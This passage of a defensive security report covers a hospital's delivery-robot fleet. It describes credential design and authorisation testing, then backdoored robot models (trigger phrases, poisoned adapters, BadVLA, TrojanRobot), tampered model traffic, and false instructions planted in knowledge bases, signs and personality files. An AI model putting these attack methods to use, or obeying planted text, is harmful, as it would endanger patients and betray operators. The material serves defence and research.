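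The CAI tests took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that the times are approximate and not controlled measurements. A separate human-led team tested the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. In their summary, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that finding such flaws used to take months, which is hard to reconcile with the 33-hour estimate.

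Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and a defence product for robots, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI makes attacks easy. Laflamme, who found the G1 flaw, is a co-author. CAI is open source, so other researchers can test how well it works on their own robots.

The study doesn't show that a beginner could have found these flaws, because specialists in robot security supervised the tool. The DJI case is more useful evidence of what a beginner could do, because Azdoufal wasn't trying to break into anything and his coding assistant worked out DJI's private protocol for him. But he was a software engineer, so he wasn't a beginner either.

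Together, the two cases suggest that a vendor can no longer rely on its protocol being too obscure for attackers to understand. AI tools have also become better at finding mistakes in program logic, such as a missing ownership check. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in Anthropic's December tests, Claude found 11 of 21 known past bugs of this general kind when simply pointed at the code. Those tests covered ordinary software, which is also what runs on the servers behind a robot fleet.

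### One identity for each robot

The vendor should give every robot its own private key and certificate. The key should be stored in a security chip that never releases it, since tokay0's attack began with credentials copied from a robot vacuum. When a robot connects, the broker checks its certificate to identify it.

The broker should then allow robot 117 only to subscribe to its own command channel and publish on its own status channel. The vendor can write one rule for the whole fleet, with a blank for the robot's identity that the broker fills in each time a robot connects. The identity has to come from the certificate. If the broker uses a name that the client chooses, an attacker can log in with one robot's certificate and another robot's name.

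A thief who copied robot 117's credentials could read its orders and send false reports, for example that it had delivered a drug when it hadn't. Robots only need to receive commands, so the thief couldn't use the credentials to publish commands to any robot, including 117.

Suppose the hospital's vendor has 200 robots at each of 25 hospitals, or 5,000 in total, and each robot's credentials have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* robots each carry a credential that would expose the hospital, the chance that a theft exposes it within a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

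| How the vendor issues credentials | Robots that one theft exposes | Yearly chance that the hospital has a robot exposed | Average number of the hospital's 200 robots exposed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential shared by the whole fleet | 5,000 | 99.3% | 199 |
| One per hospital, limited to its robots | 200 | 18.1% | 36 |
| One per robot, limited to its own channels | 1 | 18.1% | 0.2 |
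| One per robot, with no limit on channels | 5,000 | 99.3% | 199 |

When 25 hospitals share one credential, a theft at any of them exposes the robots at all 25, even if the other hospitals lock up their own robots. Giving each hospital its own credential removes that risk. Giving each robot its own credential doesn't make a theft at a hospital less likely, but it reduces the number of robots exposed by one theft from 200 to one.

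The last row of the table describes the mistake DJI and Shark made. Giving each vacuum its own identity didn't protect it because permissions weren't limited to that vacuum, so a certificate or token from one worked for others. A vendor can truthfully say that each robot has its own certificate and still have this flaw.

The theft rate is invented, and real thefts may not be independent. An attacker who found a way to copy credentials over Bluetooth could collect them from every robot in a corridor. The third row would then be too optimistic, although the attacker would still have to steal from each robot in turn.

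Even if each robot has its own credentials, the dispatch program still needs credentials that let it command every robot it serves. An attacker who steals them could reach all 5,000 robots, much as the stolen management key opened the Go1's tunnel. The vendor can limit the damage by running a separate dispatch program for each hospital, with its own credentials. An attacker who stole one program's credentials could then reach at most 200 robots.

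### Checking the person behind each request

The server receives requests from nurses, technicians and the vendor's own staff as well as from robots. For each request from a person, it has to check that the robot belongs to that person's organisation and that the person's job allows the action.

The vendor should put this check in shared code that every request must pass through. If programmers have to add it to each new function themselves, they will eventually forget to do so. A function should refuse all callers until someone explicitly allows access to it.

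The check also depends on a correct record of who owns each robot. If anyone who knows a robot's serial number can register it to a new account, an attacker can become its recorded owner. Registration should therefore require a step that only someone at the robot can complete, such as reading a one-time code from its screen. Any existing owner should have to release the robot first. When the hospital sells or scraps a robot, the vendor should end the old accounts' access the same day.

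Access tokens should also expire quickly. A token that lasts an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts 180 days, as HOBOT's did. Robot 117 can use the private key in its chip to request a new token every hour, but anyone else who has that key can do the same. With hourly renewal, the whole fleet may also lose its connection within an hour if the server that issues the tokens fails. The vendor also needs a way to cancel credentials before they expire, especially during an incident.

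### Commands that affect the whole fleet

Very few commands, such as a software update, a new map or a change to the speed limit, need to go to all 200 robots at once. The dispatch program that handles ordinary deliveries shouldn't have permission to send these commands. A separate service with its own credentials should send each one after two people have approved it.

The two approvals need to be hard to steal together. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used tokens stolen from two engineers to start and approve the same release. The tokens would not have been enough if each engineer had also had to confirm on a physical security key, provided the attacker couldn't change that requirement. For the delivery robots, one approver could work for the vendor and the other for the hospital, so an attacker would have to break into both organisations.

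One authorised person should be able to stop the fleet in an emergency, since waiting for a second person could get someone hurt. Restarting it can require two people. A false stop would still delay medicines, so the server should record who ordered each stop.

An attacker could avoid the special service by sending ordinary delivery commands to each robot in turn. The broker could slow this attack by limiting how many robots the dispatch program can send new orders to each minute. At 20 deliveries a day each, the hospital's 200 robots make 4,000 deliveries a day, or about three a minute on average. A limit of 20 robots a minute would leave room for busy periods, but an attacker would need ten minutes to reach the whole fleet. The delay is useful only if reaching the limit also triggers an alarm and someone responds to it.

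None of these rules would stop an attacker who logs in as the broker's administrator, as the researchers could at Hookii. The vendor should change the factory password, require a physical security key and keep the administrator's page off the public internet. It can also have the dispatch program put the robot's identity, the time and a serial number in each order before signing it. The robot would then reject orders that the administrator had invented, altered or repeated, though the administrator could still block genuine ones.

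### Testing with two robots and two accounts

The hospital can test the most important of these protections by trying to reach one of its robots from another robot's account. The vendor first has to register the second robot to a separate test customer, and the server should then refuse the connection. If both robots were registered to the hospital, a successful connection might be legitimate.

The hospital needs the vendor's written permission, and both sides should agree to name only these two robots in the requests. If the wildcard test succeeds, the tester may receive data from other hospitals, so the vendor should run it on a copy of the service that contains no real customers.

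Before testing, the team should confirm that the first account can command the first robot. Otherwise, a refusal might only mean that the service is down or that someone mistyped a command. The team can then make the following attempts, using a harmless command such as playing a sound.

| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Request the second robot's map, location or secret key from the first account | The server refuses |
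| Send the second robot a command from the first account | The server refuses, and the robot doesn't react |
| Use the first robot's credentials on the second robot's channels | The broker refuses both reading and publishing |
| Subscribe to all channels with one robot's credentials, on the copy of the service | The broker refuses, and no messages arrive |
| Use an expired token, or the account of someone who has left | The server refuses |
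| Transfer the second robot to a new owner and try the old owner's account | The server refuses |
| Order an update for both robots with one person's approval | The command waits for a second person |

The team should watch the second robot as well as the server's replies. Some brokers accept a forbidden command without an error and then discard it, while a badly written server could return an error after sending the command. The vendor's logs should also record each failed attempt, and hundreds in a row should trigger an alert to the vendor.

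Testing through the official phone app isn't enough, because the app may show only the robots an account owns even if the server would answer a request about any robot. Azdoufal discovered DJI's flaw because he had written his own app. The tester has to send requests directly to the server, which normally means hiring a security laboratory or watching the vendor's engineers run the test.

A server that refuses a stranger's request for one function may still accept requests for others. Unitree's missing check was in the service for recovering keys, and a tester who tried only to steer someone else's G1 could have missed it. The vendor should keep a complete list of the requests its servers accept and automatically test each one from a stranger's account. It should run these tests whenever it changes the servers, because a single edit to a permission rule can expose the whole fleet without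 any change to the robots.

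## Vetting downloaded AI models before a robot runs them

The vision model on the hospital's robots is another outside component that the vendor downloads and signs. Like a software package, a model file can contain a program that attacks the robot as soon as the file is loaded. Even without a hidden program, a model can be dangerous if someone trained it to misbehave in certain situations. A safe file format removes most of the risk from hidden programs. Malicious training is much harder to detect, and no check that researchers have tried on robot models catches it reliably.

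### Model files that run code

Many tools save AI models with pickle, a storage method built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add an instruction that steals keys or installs a remote-access program, and the model may still work normally afterwards. Model weights are only numbers, so loading them shouldn't require running a program, and the attack relies on developers treating a model as harmless data. The attacker gets the same rights as the program that loaded the file, which on a robot may include control of the motors.

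Safer formats hold only the model's numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. The best known is safetensors. Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing AI models, introduced it in 2022 as an alternative to pickle, according to infosecge's *CVE-2026-25874*. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the vendor can load it once on an isolated computer that holds no passwords, save the numbers as safetensors and then wipe the computer. Converting the file is safer than relying on scanners, which look for suspicious instructions in pickle files but may miss new tricks.

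Some downloads also include Python programs that define the model's structure, and a loading tool may run them automatically. Safetensors doesn't protect against these programs, so the vendor has to review them as it would any other outside software.

Robot software can also use pickle in less obvious places, such as network messages. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source toolkit for training and running robot models, lets a robot send its observations to a more powerful computer, which runs the model and returns the movements. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) describes how both machines used pickle to decode these messages without encrypting the connection or checking who was at the other end. Anyone who could reach either machine over the network could run programs on it. A data-only message format would have prevented this, and a login requirement would have blocked unauthorized users.

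The Hacker News reports that the flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded on 24 April that a demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it. The entry doesn't record any real attacks. The developers had an earlier chance to catch the problem, since infosecge found comments in LeRobot's code that made an automated checker ignore these uses of pickle.

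Hugging Face planned to fix the flaw in version 0.6.0, according to Doolpa (2026), and announced that version on 7 July in *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026). OSV's database entry, *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), last changed on 16 July, still lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version. This is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0 but doesn't confirm one, so a vendor that uses LeRobot should check how its own copy decodes messages. Converting every model file to safetensors would not have helped, because the dangerous data arrived over the network.

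### How a backdoor gets into a model

A model backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, such as a word in an instruction or an object in front of the camera. An attacker usually plants one by training the model on examples, most of which pair an ordinary input with the right answer, while the rest pair an input containing the trigger with the answer the attacker wants. Nobody can find the backdoor by reading the model file, because it consists of small changes to a great many weights.

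Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, planted backdoors in adapters for four language models that turn spoken-style instructions into commands for a robot running ROS 2. The trigger was the ordinary phrase "robot car", which appeared in about 300 of the 800 training examples. The robot moved forward when asked to move the car forward, but was supposed to turn left when asked to move the robot car forward. They tested the backdoored models in a simple simulator and on a small wheeled robot.

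When the poisoning targeted the text in which a model first restates the instruction, the trigger changed that text but rarely the robot's movement. The system then asked the model for a final command, which usually followed the person's original instruction. Poisoning the command itself, a short record of speed, turning rate and duration, worked much better. On average, the robot turned left against its instructions in 83% of triggered tests. A defence that checks only a model's explanation would therefore miss poisoning in the command.

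Without the trigger, the poisoned models still carried out more than 93% of instructions correctly, compared with nearly 100% before the attack. Someone who downloads an adapter from a stranger has no clean version of it to compare against, so they couldn't notice this drop.

Other backdoors take even less effort. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attacked the planner of a household robot by poisoning its soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that adapts a large model to one job, much as an adapter does. They left the large model unchanged. They tested seven language models, each with two nonsense words as triggers. When a request contained a trigger, the models produced 97% to 100% of the harmful steps the attacker wanted, such as finding a knife and cutting someone's hand. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of the plans were free of those steps.

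Al Nahian and colleagues also ran ordinary plans from five of the models in a household simulator. Average task success was 2 to 7 points higher after the attack. The backdoor probably didn't improve the planners, since results for single tasks changed by as much as 56 points in one direction and 37 in the other. But with that much variation, a buyer who looked only at task scores might have chosen the poisoned model.

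### Backdoors in vision and movement

Both of those attacks produce a bad plan or command that another program could inspect. A vision-language-action model turns images directly into movements, so there may be no written plan to check. *BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor in two such open-source models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA. The researchers first trained the part that interprets camera images to react very differently when a trigger was in view. They then kept that part fixed and trained the rest of the model only on clean examples, so it never learned what to do with the strange signals that the trigger produced. An audit of only the second stage would have found nothing wrong with its training data.

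Without the backdoor, OpenVLA completed 95% to 98% of its simulated tasks. The backdoor lowered that by at most five percentage points when the trigger was absent. When the trigger was in view, success fell to zero in almost every set of tasks and to 5% in the others. A red mug was about as effective a trigger as an artificial block of pixels. On SpatialVLA, the backdoor lowered success without the trigger from 80% to 70% on one of three tasks and left the other two unchanged. With the trigger, success fell to zero on all three.

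The attack makes the robot fail but doesn't control how it fails. The arm starts on the right path, then drifts away and misses the object, which could look like an ordinary error. The researchers tested the attack only in simulators and left open whether an attacker could make such a model perform a specific harmful movement. They also tried two simpler ways of poisoning OpenVLA, and both left it unable to do anything, with or without the trigger. If that result holds generally, adding a few bad examples to a public dataset may not be enough to plant a usable backdoor in such a model.

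Tampering with a robot's vision can also mislead a planner that works correctly. *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) inserted a malicious vision module into the software that controls a robot arm. In one example, the arm was asked to put rubbish in a bin and tried to put the bin in the rubbish. In another, it swapped a person with the object it was supposed to bring them. The attack succeeded far less often on the real arm than in simulation, which is a reason to treat BadVLA's near-perfect simulator results with caution.

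The strongest versions of Wang and colleagues' attack used a hidden system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every request, and did not change the weights. Researchers at Michigan Technological University also put a backdoor in a robot's instructions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Michigan Technological University Researchers Demonstrate History-Based Backdoor Attacks on LLM-Powered Robots* (2026). Inspecting the weights would miss both attacks, so the vendor has to vet stored prompts as part of the model.

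### How a poisoned model would reach a robot

All four teams installed the backdoor themselves. They showed what a poisoned model can do once a robot runs it, but they assumed that an attacker could get the model onto the robot.

| Study | What the attacker poisons | Where the researchers ran it | Delivery they assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Wei-Kocsis | An adapter for a language model | Simulator and small wheeled robot | A robot builder downloads the adapter from a public site |
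| Al Nahian and colleagues | A soft prompt for a language model | Simulator, plus a demonstration on a real arm | A contractor trains the soft prompt or supplies the data |
| *BadVLA* | A vision-language-action model | Simulators | A company pays someone else to train its model |
| Wang and colleagues | A vision module or its prompt | Simulator and real arm | Someone adds the module to the robot's software |

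A malicious adapter is the easiest of these attacks to imagine at the hospital's vendor. Adapters are small, so people share them freely, and attackers have already used stolen accounts to publish poisoned software packages. The attack requires only that the robot builder trust the download. TrojanRobot makes a bigger assumption, that the attacker can add a module to the robot's software, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to do harm.

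Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the MuTRAP researchers, argues that outsourcing makes the threat practical. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, quotes him saying that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one from a third party that has the expertise or computing power to train it. He adds that the attacker would need to know the application and the model's design, which fits a contractor better than an anonymous stranger. None of the four studies reports finding a backdoored model on a robot in commercial use.

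The attacker also has to get the trigger to the robot. If the trigger is a nonsense word, it has to appear in a nurse's request, so an outsider would need an accomplice or a way to insert text into the ordering system. A visitor could deliver a visual trigger by leaving an object in a corridor. With an ordinary phrase like "robot car", the attacker doesn't have to do anything because somebody will eventually say it, but this also makes the backdoor easier to discover.

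### Signatures, scans and retraining

A publisher can sign a model as it would a software package. The signature should cover the fingerprints of every file, including the weights, adapters, settings and stored prompts, because an attacker could change any file it leaves out without invalidating the signature.

As with software, a valid signature shows where a model came from, not that it behaves well. A publisher may unknowingly sign a backdoored model, for example after adapting one that somebody else had poisoned. File scanners don't catch the backdoor either, because malicious weights are only numbers, just like clean ones.

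Retraining a downloaded model may not remove a backdoor. In *BadVLA*, the researchers retrained poisoned models for new groups of tasks. The models learned the new tasks, but the trigger still worked, with average attack success of 91% to 98%. Adding noise to the camera images or compressing them heavily barely weakened the attack. The new tasks came from the same family of simulated tests, so longer training on very different tasks might be more effective.

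When the poisoned part is small, replacing it is a better option. In the attacks by Xie and Wei-Kocsis and by Al Nahian and colleagues, the large model was clean, and the backdoor was in an adapter or soft prompt, which a robot vendor could train for itself. Training a new one from the clean model would remove the backdoor, provided the vendor doesn't reuse the attacker's training data.

Trigger search looks for an input that sets off abnormal behaviour. Some methods work backwards from the model's outputs, adjusting candidate words until a sequence produces a suspicious result. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that these methods look for one dominant trigger and will struggle with a model that has many, but they didn't test this and left defences for later work. Another approach hides words in a request one at a time and checks whether the answer changes sharply. It can expose a trigger in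 the request, but the vendor would have to run it on every request, which multiplies the computing needed.

Retraining and most trigger searches require the model's weights, so the vendor can use these methods on the downloaded vision model, but a customer of a hosted model normally can't. Checking a model's plans and commands doesn't require the weights.

### Asking a second model to check the first

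Xie and Wei-Kocsis placed a second language model between the planner and the robot. It blocked any proposed command that didn't match the person's instruction. This reduced the attack's success rate from 83% to about 20%, with little effect on normal instructions. But the time from instruction to movement rose from under one second to eight or nine seconds.

That nine-second delay makes the check too slow for steering around a patient. It matters much less for a delivery plan, because the robot can wait before it leaves the pharmacy. The 20% is more worrying, because if each triggered command independently had a 20% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But the check issues a warning whenever it blocks a command, so if someone is monitoring the warnings, the vendor could stop the robot after the first few.

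The test was also easy for the second model, because a left turn plainly contradicts an instruction to go forward. A harmful plan can be harder to spot when each of its steps looks reasonable. PROTEA, a defence from the same Binghamton University group as MuTRAP, tries to catch such plans. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with many harmless steps in between.

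PROTEA works through a plan in this order:

1. It removes objects that play no part in the plan from the description of the room.
2. A language model acting as a judge examines the next step, together with the steps before it and the current state of the objects.
3. If the judge finds the step harmful, the robot stops.
4. Otherwise, another call to a language model updates the state of the objects, for instance to record that the cup now contains bleach, and the judge moves on to the next step.

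Altaweel and colleagues built a test set from 750 ordinary household plans by adding harmful behaviour such as fire hazards, poisoning and the loss of important items. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the judge the whole plan at once. With that method, the best judge caught 96% of harmful plans and the worst caught 51%.

Going step by step helped the three weaker judges, especially when the harmful steps were far apart. With the three stronger judges, it caught about as many harmful plans as the simpler method but raised more false alarms. For Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 69%, as the judge began flagging innocent steps such as walking towards a bin. A vendor with a strong judge model should therefore try the simpler method first. All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

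False alarms are a bigger problem in a hospital than the test scores suggest. With the simpler method, 96% of alarms from the most reliable judge were correct, and it caught 86% of harmful plans. If the test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, that judge wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the hospital's 4,000 deliveries a day would produce roughly 130 false alarms, and staff would soon start to ignore them. The real number might be lower because delivery plans are more uniform than household chores, and the vendor could approve the most common routes in advance.

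The judges had the most trouble detecting harm that involved losing important items, such as keys or phones. A delivery robot could cause similar harm by leaving medicine in the wrong place, which is probably the harm an attacker could most easily disguise as a normal delivery.

Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on plans that came from their own injections, not from planners with a MuTRAP backdoor, so how well it works against MuTRAP is unknown. They also don't report how much delay it adds. It can need two model calls per step, so a ten-step plan could take up to 20 calls.

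PROTEA also relies on an accurate description of the robot's surroundings. If a poisoned vision module wrongly reports that a corridor is empty, a plan to drive down it will look safe. And with a vision-language-action model like the ones in *BadVLA*, the judge may have no plan to check. To guard against these attacks, the robot needs separate sensors and limits on its motion that the model can't change.

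### How many tests are enough

The calculation for staged updates also gives the number of test runs a model needs. If a fault appears at random in a fraction *p* of runs, testers need about 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that appears in one run out of 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs.

| How often the fault appears | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | One robot at 20 deliveries a day | All 200 robots |
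|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days | Under 2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months | 18 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 years | 7.5 days |

One test robot would take too long to find the rarest of these faults, and testing on the whole fleet would expose every patient to them. A simulator can do 30,000 runs much faster, but it finds only faults that also occur in the simulated hospital.

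A backdoor invalidates the calculation because its trigger doesn't appear at random. Al Nahian and colleagues built each trigger from two word pieces. GPT-2, the oldest kind of model they attacked, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces, so there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs, and trying one per second would take about 80 years. Thirty thousand successful deliveries would show that the model handles ordinary requests well, but they would provide almost no evidence of how it handles a request that contains the trigger.

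Testers can sometimes find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, because other words may set it off too. Al Nahian and colleagues measured how often words that were not triggers produced the harmful plan. In a model with ten triggers chosen by hand, this happened up to 72% of the time, so a tester who added odd words to requests would have found the backdoor within minutes. Their own method of choosing triggers cut the rate to 2.5% with ten triggers and 1.6% with 20. Even at those rates, about 120 and 190 tests respectively would give a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor, if the tests were independent. They may not be, because some words could resemble the triggers more than others, so testers should use many different words. These tests take little effort and could expose a backdoor that would stay hidden through 30,000 normal deliveries.

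Testers can also reword ordinary requests, which would probably have found the "robot car" backdoor. For vision models, they can put unfamiliar objects and stickers in view. In *BadVLA*, a patch covering 1% of the image was enough to have an effect, and its position hardly mattered, so testers don't need to try every object in every position.

In the Michigan attack, the trigger is a rare sequence of the robot's own past movements, such as turning clockwise and then sliding right and left. A tester who restarts the robot before each trial might never produce the sequence. Some tests should therefore run for hours without a restart and include unusual manoeuvres.

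### Accepting a new model or adapter

The vendor should complete these steps before it signs an update that contains a new model, and give the hospital the results.

1. List every file, including adapters, settings and stored prompts. Record who trained the original model, who adapted it and where their data came from.
2. Reject formats that can run code, or convert the files on an isolated computer. Review any program that comes with the model.
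3. Check the publisher's signature and every file's fingerprint, then store the approved copy on the vendor's private mirror. Robots should never download a model directly from a public site.
4. If an outsider trained a small adapter or soft prompt, consider training a replacement from the clean model with data the vendor has reviewed.
5. Run the same normal tasks on the new model and the current one. Investigate any drop, but don't treat a good score as evidence that the model has no backdoor.
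6. Repeat a sample of those tasks with changes that should make no difference: reworded requests, at least 200 unrelated words, unfamiliar objects and long runs without a restart. If a plan or movement changes sharply, hold the model back until someone can explain why.
7. Search the weights for triggers if a suitable tool exists for that type of model, and record which kinds of trigger the tool can't find.
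8. Put an independent check between the model and the robot where there is a plan or command to read. The checking model should come from a different developer, so that one poisoned source can't supply both. Measure its delay and false alarms on a normal day's requests.
9. Install the model on a few robots first, and keep the old version ready to restore.

Vetting should restart from the first step whenever any of the files changes, even if the change is only a new adapter or a few lines in a prompt. If the vendor can't find out who trained a model, the hospital should not let that model control robots that move among patients, however well it scores.

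## Connecting a robot to an AI model hosted by another company

The hospital's vendor can't run the checks for downloaded models on the hosted language model, because the AI company doesn't share the weights. The vendor can inspect only the contents of each request and response. Attackers can interfere with both, and the AI company can change the model between requests.

### One planning request, out and back

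When a nurse asks for antibiotics, the vendor cloud turns the request into a prompt, which is all the text and images the model receives. The model has no built-in knowledge of this hospital, so the prompt has to describe it. On the ground robot that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, one program assembles each prompt from the user's instruction, a description of the scene, the task history and the stored safety rules. For a delivery, the prompt might include a list of wards and lifts, the robot's position, the actions it can perform and the areas it must avoid.

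Some robots also send images to the cloud. Guo and Li's small robot converts speech to text on board, then uploads the text with a camera image. In their test, compression reduced the image from about 3.2 MB to 1.9 MB. The smaller file uploads faster, but faces in it are probably still recognisable.

Encryption doesn't hide the prompt from the vendor cloud or the AI company. Even an eavesdropper can learn something from the size and timing of encrypted messages. Gong and colleagues describe studies in which encrypted traffic revealed when a robot vacuum was cleaning and which movements an industrial robot was making.

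The model's reply has to be in a form that the robot's software can use. In Guo and Li's system, the reply has separate fields for the user's intention, the objects in view, a spoken response and a list of actions. The robot speaks the response and looks up each action among its prepared motions, so the model chooses a motion such as "celebrate" but doesn't control each motor. The rules that check the list run in the cloud, so they can't detect changes made to the message on its way to the robot.

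### Altering messages on the way

Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, tested what an attacker could do by intercepting messages between a vacuum robot and its language model. They began with a simulation, moved to a tabletop version and then used a commercial vacuum with a small Raspberry Pi computer. The Pi connected the vacuum to ChatGPT, and a separate program recognised objects in camera images. In this man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker could read, change and insert messages in both directions.

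The researchers tried four attacks with three ChatGPT models, two that altered what the robot sent and two that altered the model's replies. According to Gong and colleagues, the attacker could remove obstacles from the robot's report, give the user false feedback or replace a safe reply with an unsafe motor command. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model that orders a robot vacuum to stop cleaning and an attacker who changes the order to "continue". Shaikh and colleagues report that their attacks bypassed safety rules and overrode motor commands, causing the robot to behave unsafely.

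A more careful model wouldn't protect against a changed reply, because the attacker changes it after the model has answered. If the attacker instead deletes an obstacle from the report the robot sends to the model, even an excellent model may return a plan that doesn't account for that obstacle.

The attack works because the robot accepts whatever arrives over the connection. An encrypted connection would have stopped it if the robot had checked the server's certificate. AI companies normally require encryption, so an outsider usually needs another mistake, such as a developer turning off the certificate check during testing and forgetting to turn it back on. The study is good evidence of what happens once an attacker can alter the messages, but it doesn't establish how often attackers could do so.

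In the hospital's system, the vendor cloud contacts the model, so someone on the ward's Wi-Fi can't intercept that exchange from there. The vendor cloud then sends the finished plan to the robot over the hospital's network, and that connection needs the same protection.

### False servers, stolen keys and rewritten instructions

An attacker can also replace the AI company's server with an impostor. Nagaraja and colleagues describe doing this by corrupting the system that looks up internet addresses or by manipulating certificates. The impostor would receive every prompt and write every plan. The vendor cloud's certificate check should reject the impostor unless the attacker has a certificate that passes the check.

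The impostor would usually also get the vendor's service key, a secret that software typically sends with each request to identify the vendor as a paying customer.

Someone who steals the service key can send requests at the vendor's expense and may use up the vendor's allowance, so that real deliveries fail. The key alone doesn't let the thief answer the robots' requests, but with some services it might also give access to stored files, past requests or saved instructions. Someone who could edit the saved instructions could influence every later plan for all 200 robots. The vendor should therefore use one key that can only request answers and a separate one for managing the account.

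Nagaraja and colleagues point out that an intruder on the server that contacts the model may find the service key unencrypted in the server's memory. The malicious LiteLLM versions searched for such credentials. A robot that calls the model directly, like Shaikh and colleagues' vacuum, normally needs the key on board, where anyone who takes the robot apart may be able to copy it. A safer design is for robots to log in to a relay server with their own certificates and for the relay to add the service key to their requests.

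An attacker can sometimes exploit the app that links a robot to a model, without compromising the connection or the key. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) describes a flaw in the conversation app for Reachy Mini Lite, a small robot from Pollen Robotics. The app runs on a PC and connects the robot to a language model on Hugging Face's servers. It also stores the robot's "personality", a file of instructions that the app sends to the model at the start of each session.

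If someone started the app with its web interface on, anyone who could reach the PC over the network could replace the instructions behind the robot's conversation without logging in. The change took effect immediately and could persist in later sessions, and the app had no way to notify the operator. Requiring a login would have prevented this, but encrypting the connection to Hugging Face would not have, because the app itself would send the attacker's instructions.

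### Sources that only the AI company's model can see

Some hosted models can search the web or query a database while they prepare an answer. When the AI company's servers make these calls, the robot's operator may see only the finished answer. The third attack chain that Nagaraja and colleagues trace exploits this:

1. An attacker alters an outside source, such as a knowledge base. The new entry says that an updated site policy has suspended the limits on obstacle avoidance in a certain area.
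2. The robot's local server sends the hosted model an ordinary planning request.
3. The model consults the knowledge base and receives the false entry.
4. It treats the entry as a genuine rule and returns a plan based on it.
5. The local server converts the plan into commands, and the robot carries them out.

The local server has no record that the model retrieved any outside text, so it can't check the source. The attacker gains influence over the robot's movements without breaking into the robot, the local server or the model. The attack exploits the model's use of outside text and the operator's trust in the answer.

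Nagaraja and colleagues derived this chain by analysing a diagram and did not test it on a robot. They base it on a published attack in which text from an outside source changed a language model's behaviour. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports tests of a related attack through cameras, in which text on objects such as signs can redirect a robot's decisions without anyone hacking its software. These tests make the fourth step plausible, but they don't show how easily an attacker could alter a source that a real robot's model consults.

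The hospital's robots should ignore an instruction to turn off obstacle avoidance, because the planner can choose only from a fixed list of actions. A false entry showing that the pharmacy had moved would be harder to catch, because an ordinary-looking plan could then send medicines to the wrong room.

Nagaraja and colleagues also describe how the same tools could leak data. Misleading text could make the model contact a server the attacker controls and send it parts of the prompt, such as the ward layout. The operator wouldn't see that exchange either.

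The simplest defence is to turn these tools off. If the planner needs current information, such as which lifts are out of service, the vendor cloud can fetch it from an approved source and add it to the prompt. The vendor can then record and inspect the text, although an attacker could still poison the approved source.

Filtering the text helps only partly. *RIPA* (2026), which fed misleading text to language models through a simulated robot's sensors, tested a two-stage filter. The filter blocked three of four reworded orders to abandon the current task. The first stage classified the fourth as harmless, so the second stage never examined it.

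### Hiding detail from the AI company

Certificates and well-protected keys keep strangers from accessing the prompt, but they don't limit what the AI company can see. Antonazzi, Alberti and colleagues studied a robot that sends camera images to an outside service to find the people in them (*Privacy–Preserving Robotic Perception for Object Detection in Curious Cloud Robotics*, 2025).

The researchers added a small neural network on the robot that distorts each image before sending it. They trained this network so that the outside detector could still find people in the distorted images. This type of detector considers thousands of candidate boxes in each image, and training with all of them forces the network to preserve much of the original picture, so the researchers used only a few boxes for each person. Some of these boxes fitted the person well. Others were confident mistakes by the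 detector, which the network had to learn to prevent by removing the image detail that caused them. The researchers then used a second network to simulate an attacker trying to rebuild the original images.

This training changed only the network on the robot, not the detector. *The Challenge of Domain Shift in Real–World Robotic Vision* (Antonazzi, 2025) reports results for about 500 public images of indoor scenes and about 250 images from a robot moving around a university building.

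| Images that the service receives | Accuracy on public images | Accuracy on the robot's images | People found in a stricter test on the robot's images | Similarity of the attacker's rebuilt robot images to the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 87 | 96 | 95% | 100 |
| Distorted, trained with all boxes | 76 | 87 | 86% | 81 |
| Distorted, trained with four good and four mistaken boxes per person | 69 | 85 | 80% | 61 |
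| Distorted, trained with two of each | 64 | 83 | 67% | 54 |

The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect both missed people and false detections. On the robot's images, hiding detail lowered the scores of the two more private versions by 11 to 13 points. The stricter test counts a person as found only if the detector is at least 75% confident and its box fits closely. On that test, the most private version in the table missed a third of the people. Some of those misses may be slightly misplaced boxes, but a hospital shouldn't rely on this service to keep robots away from patients.

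It is harder to judge how much privacy the distortion provides. A similarity score of 54 means that the rebuilt image has lost a lot of structure, but someone might still recognise a patient in it. *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (2026) notes that image privacy has no single measure, because what counts as private depends on the person and the task. Antonazzi also tried an attacker trained to recover edges and fine detail, but it did hardly any better on the public images.

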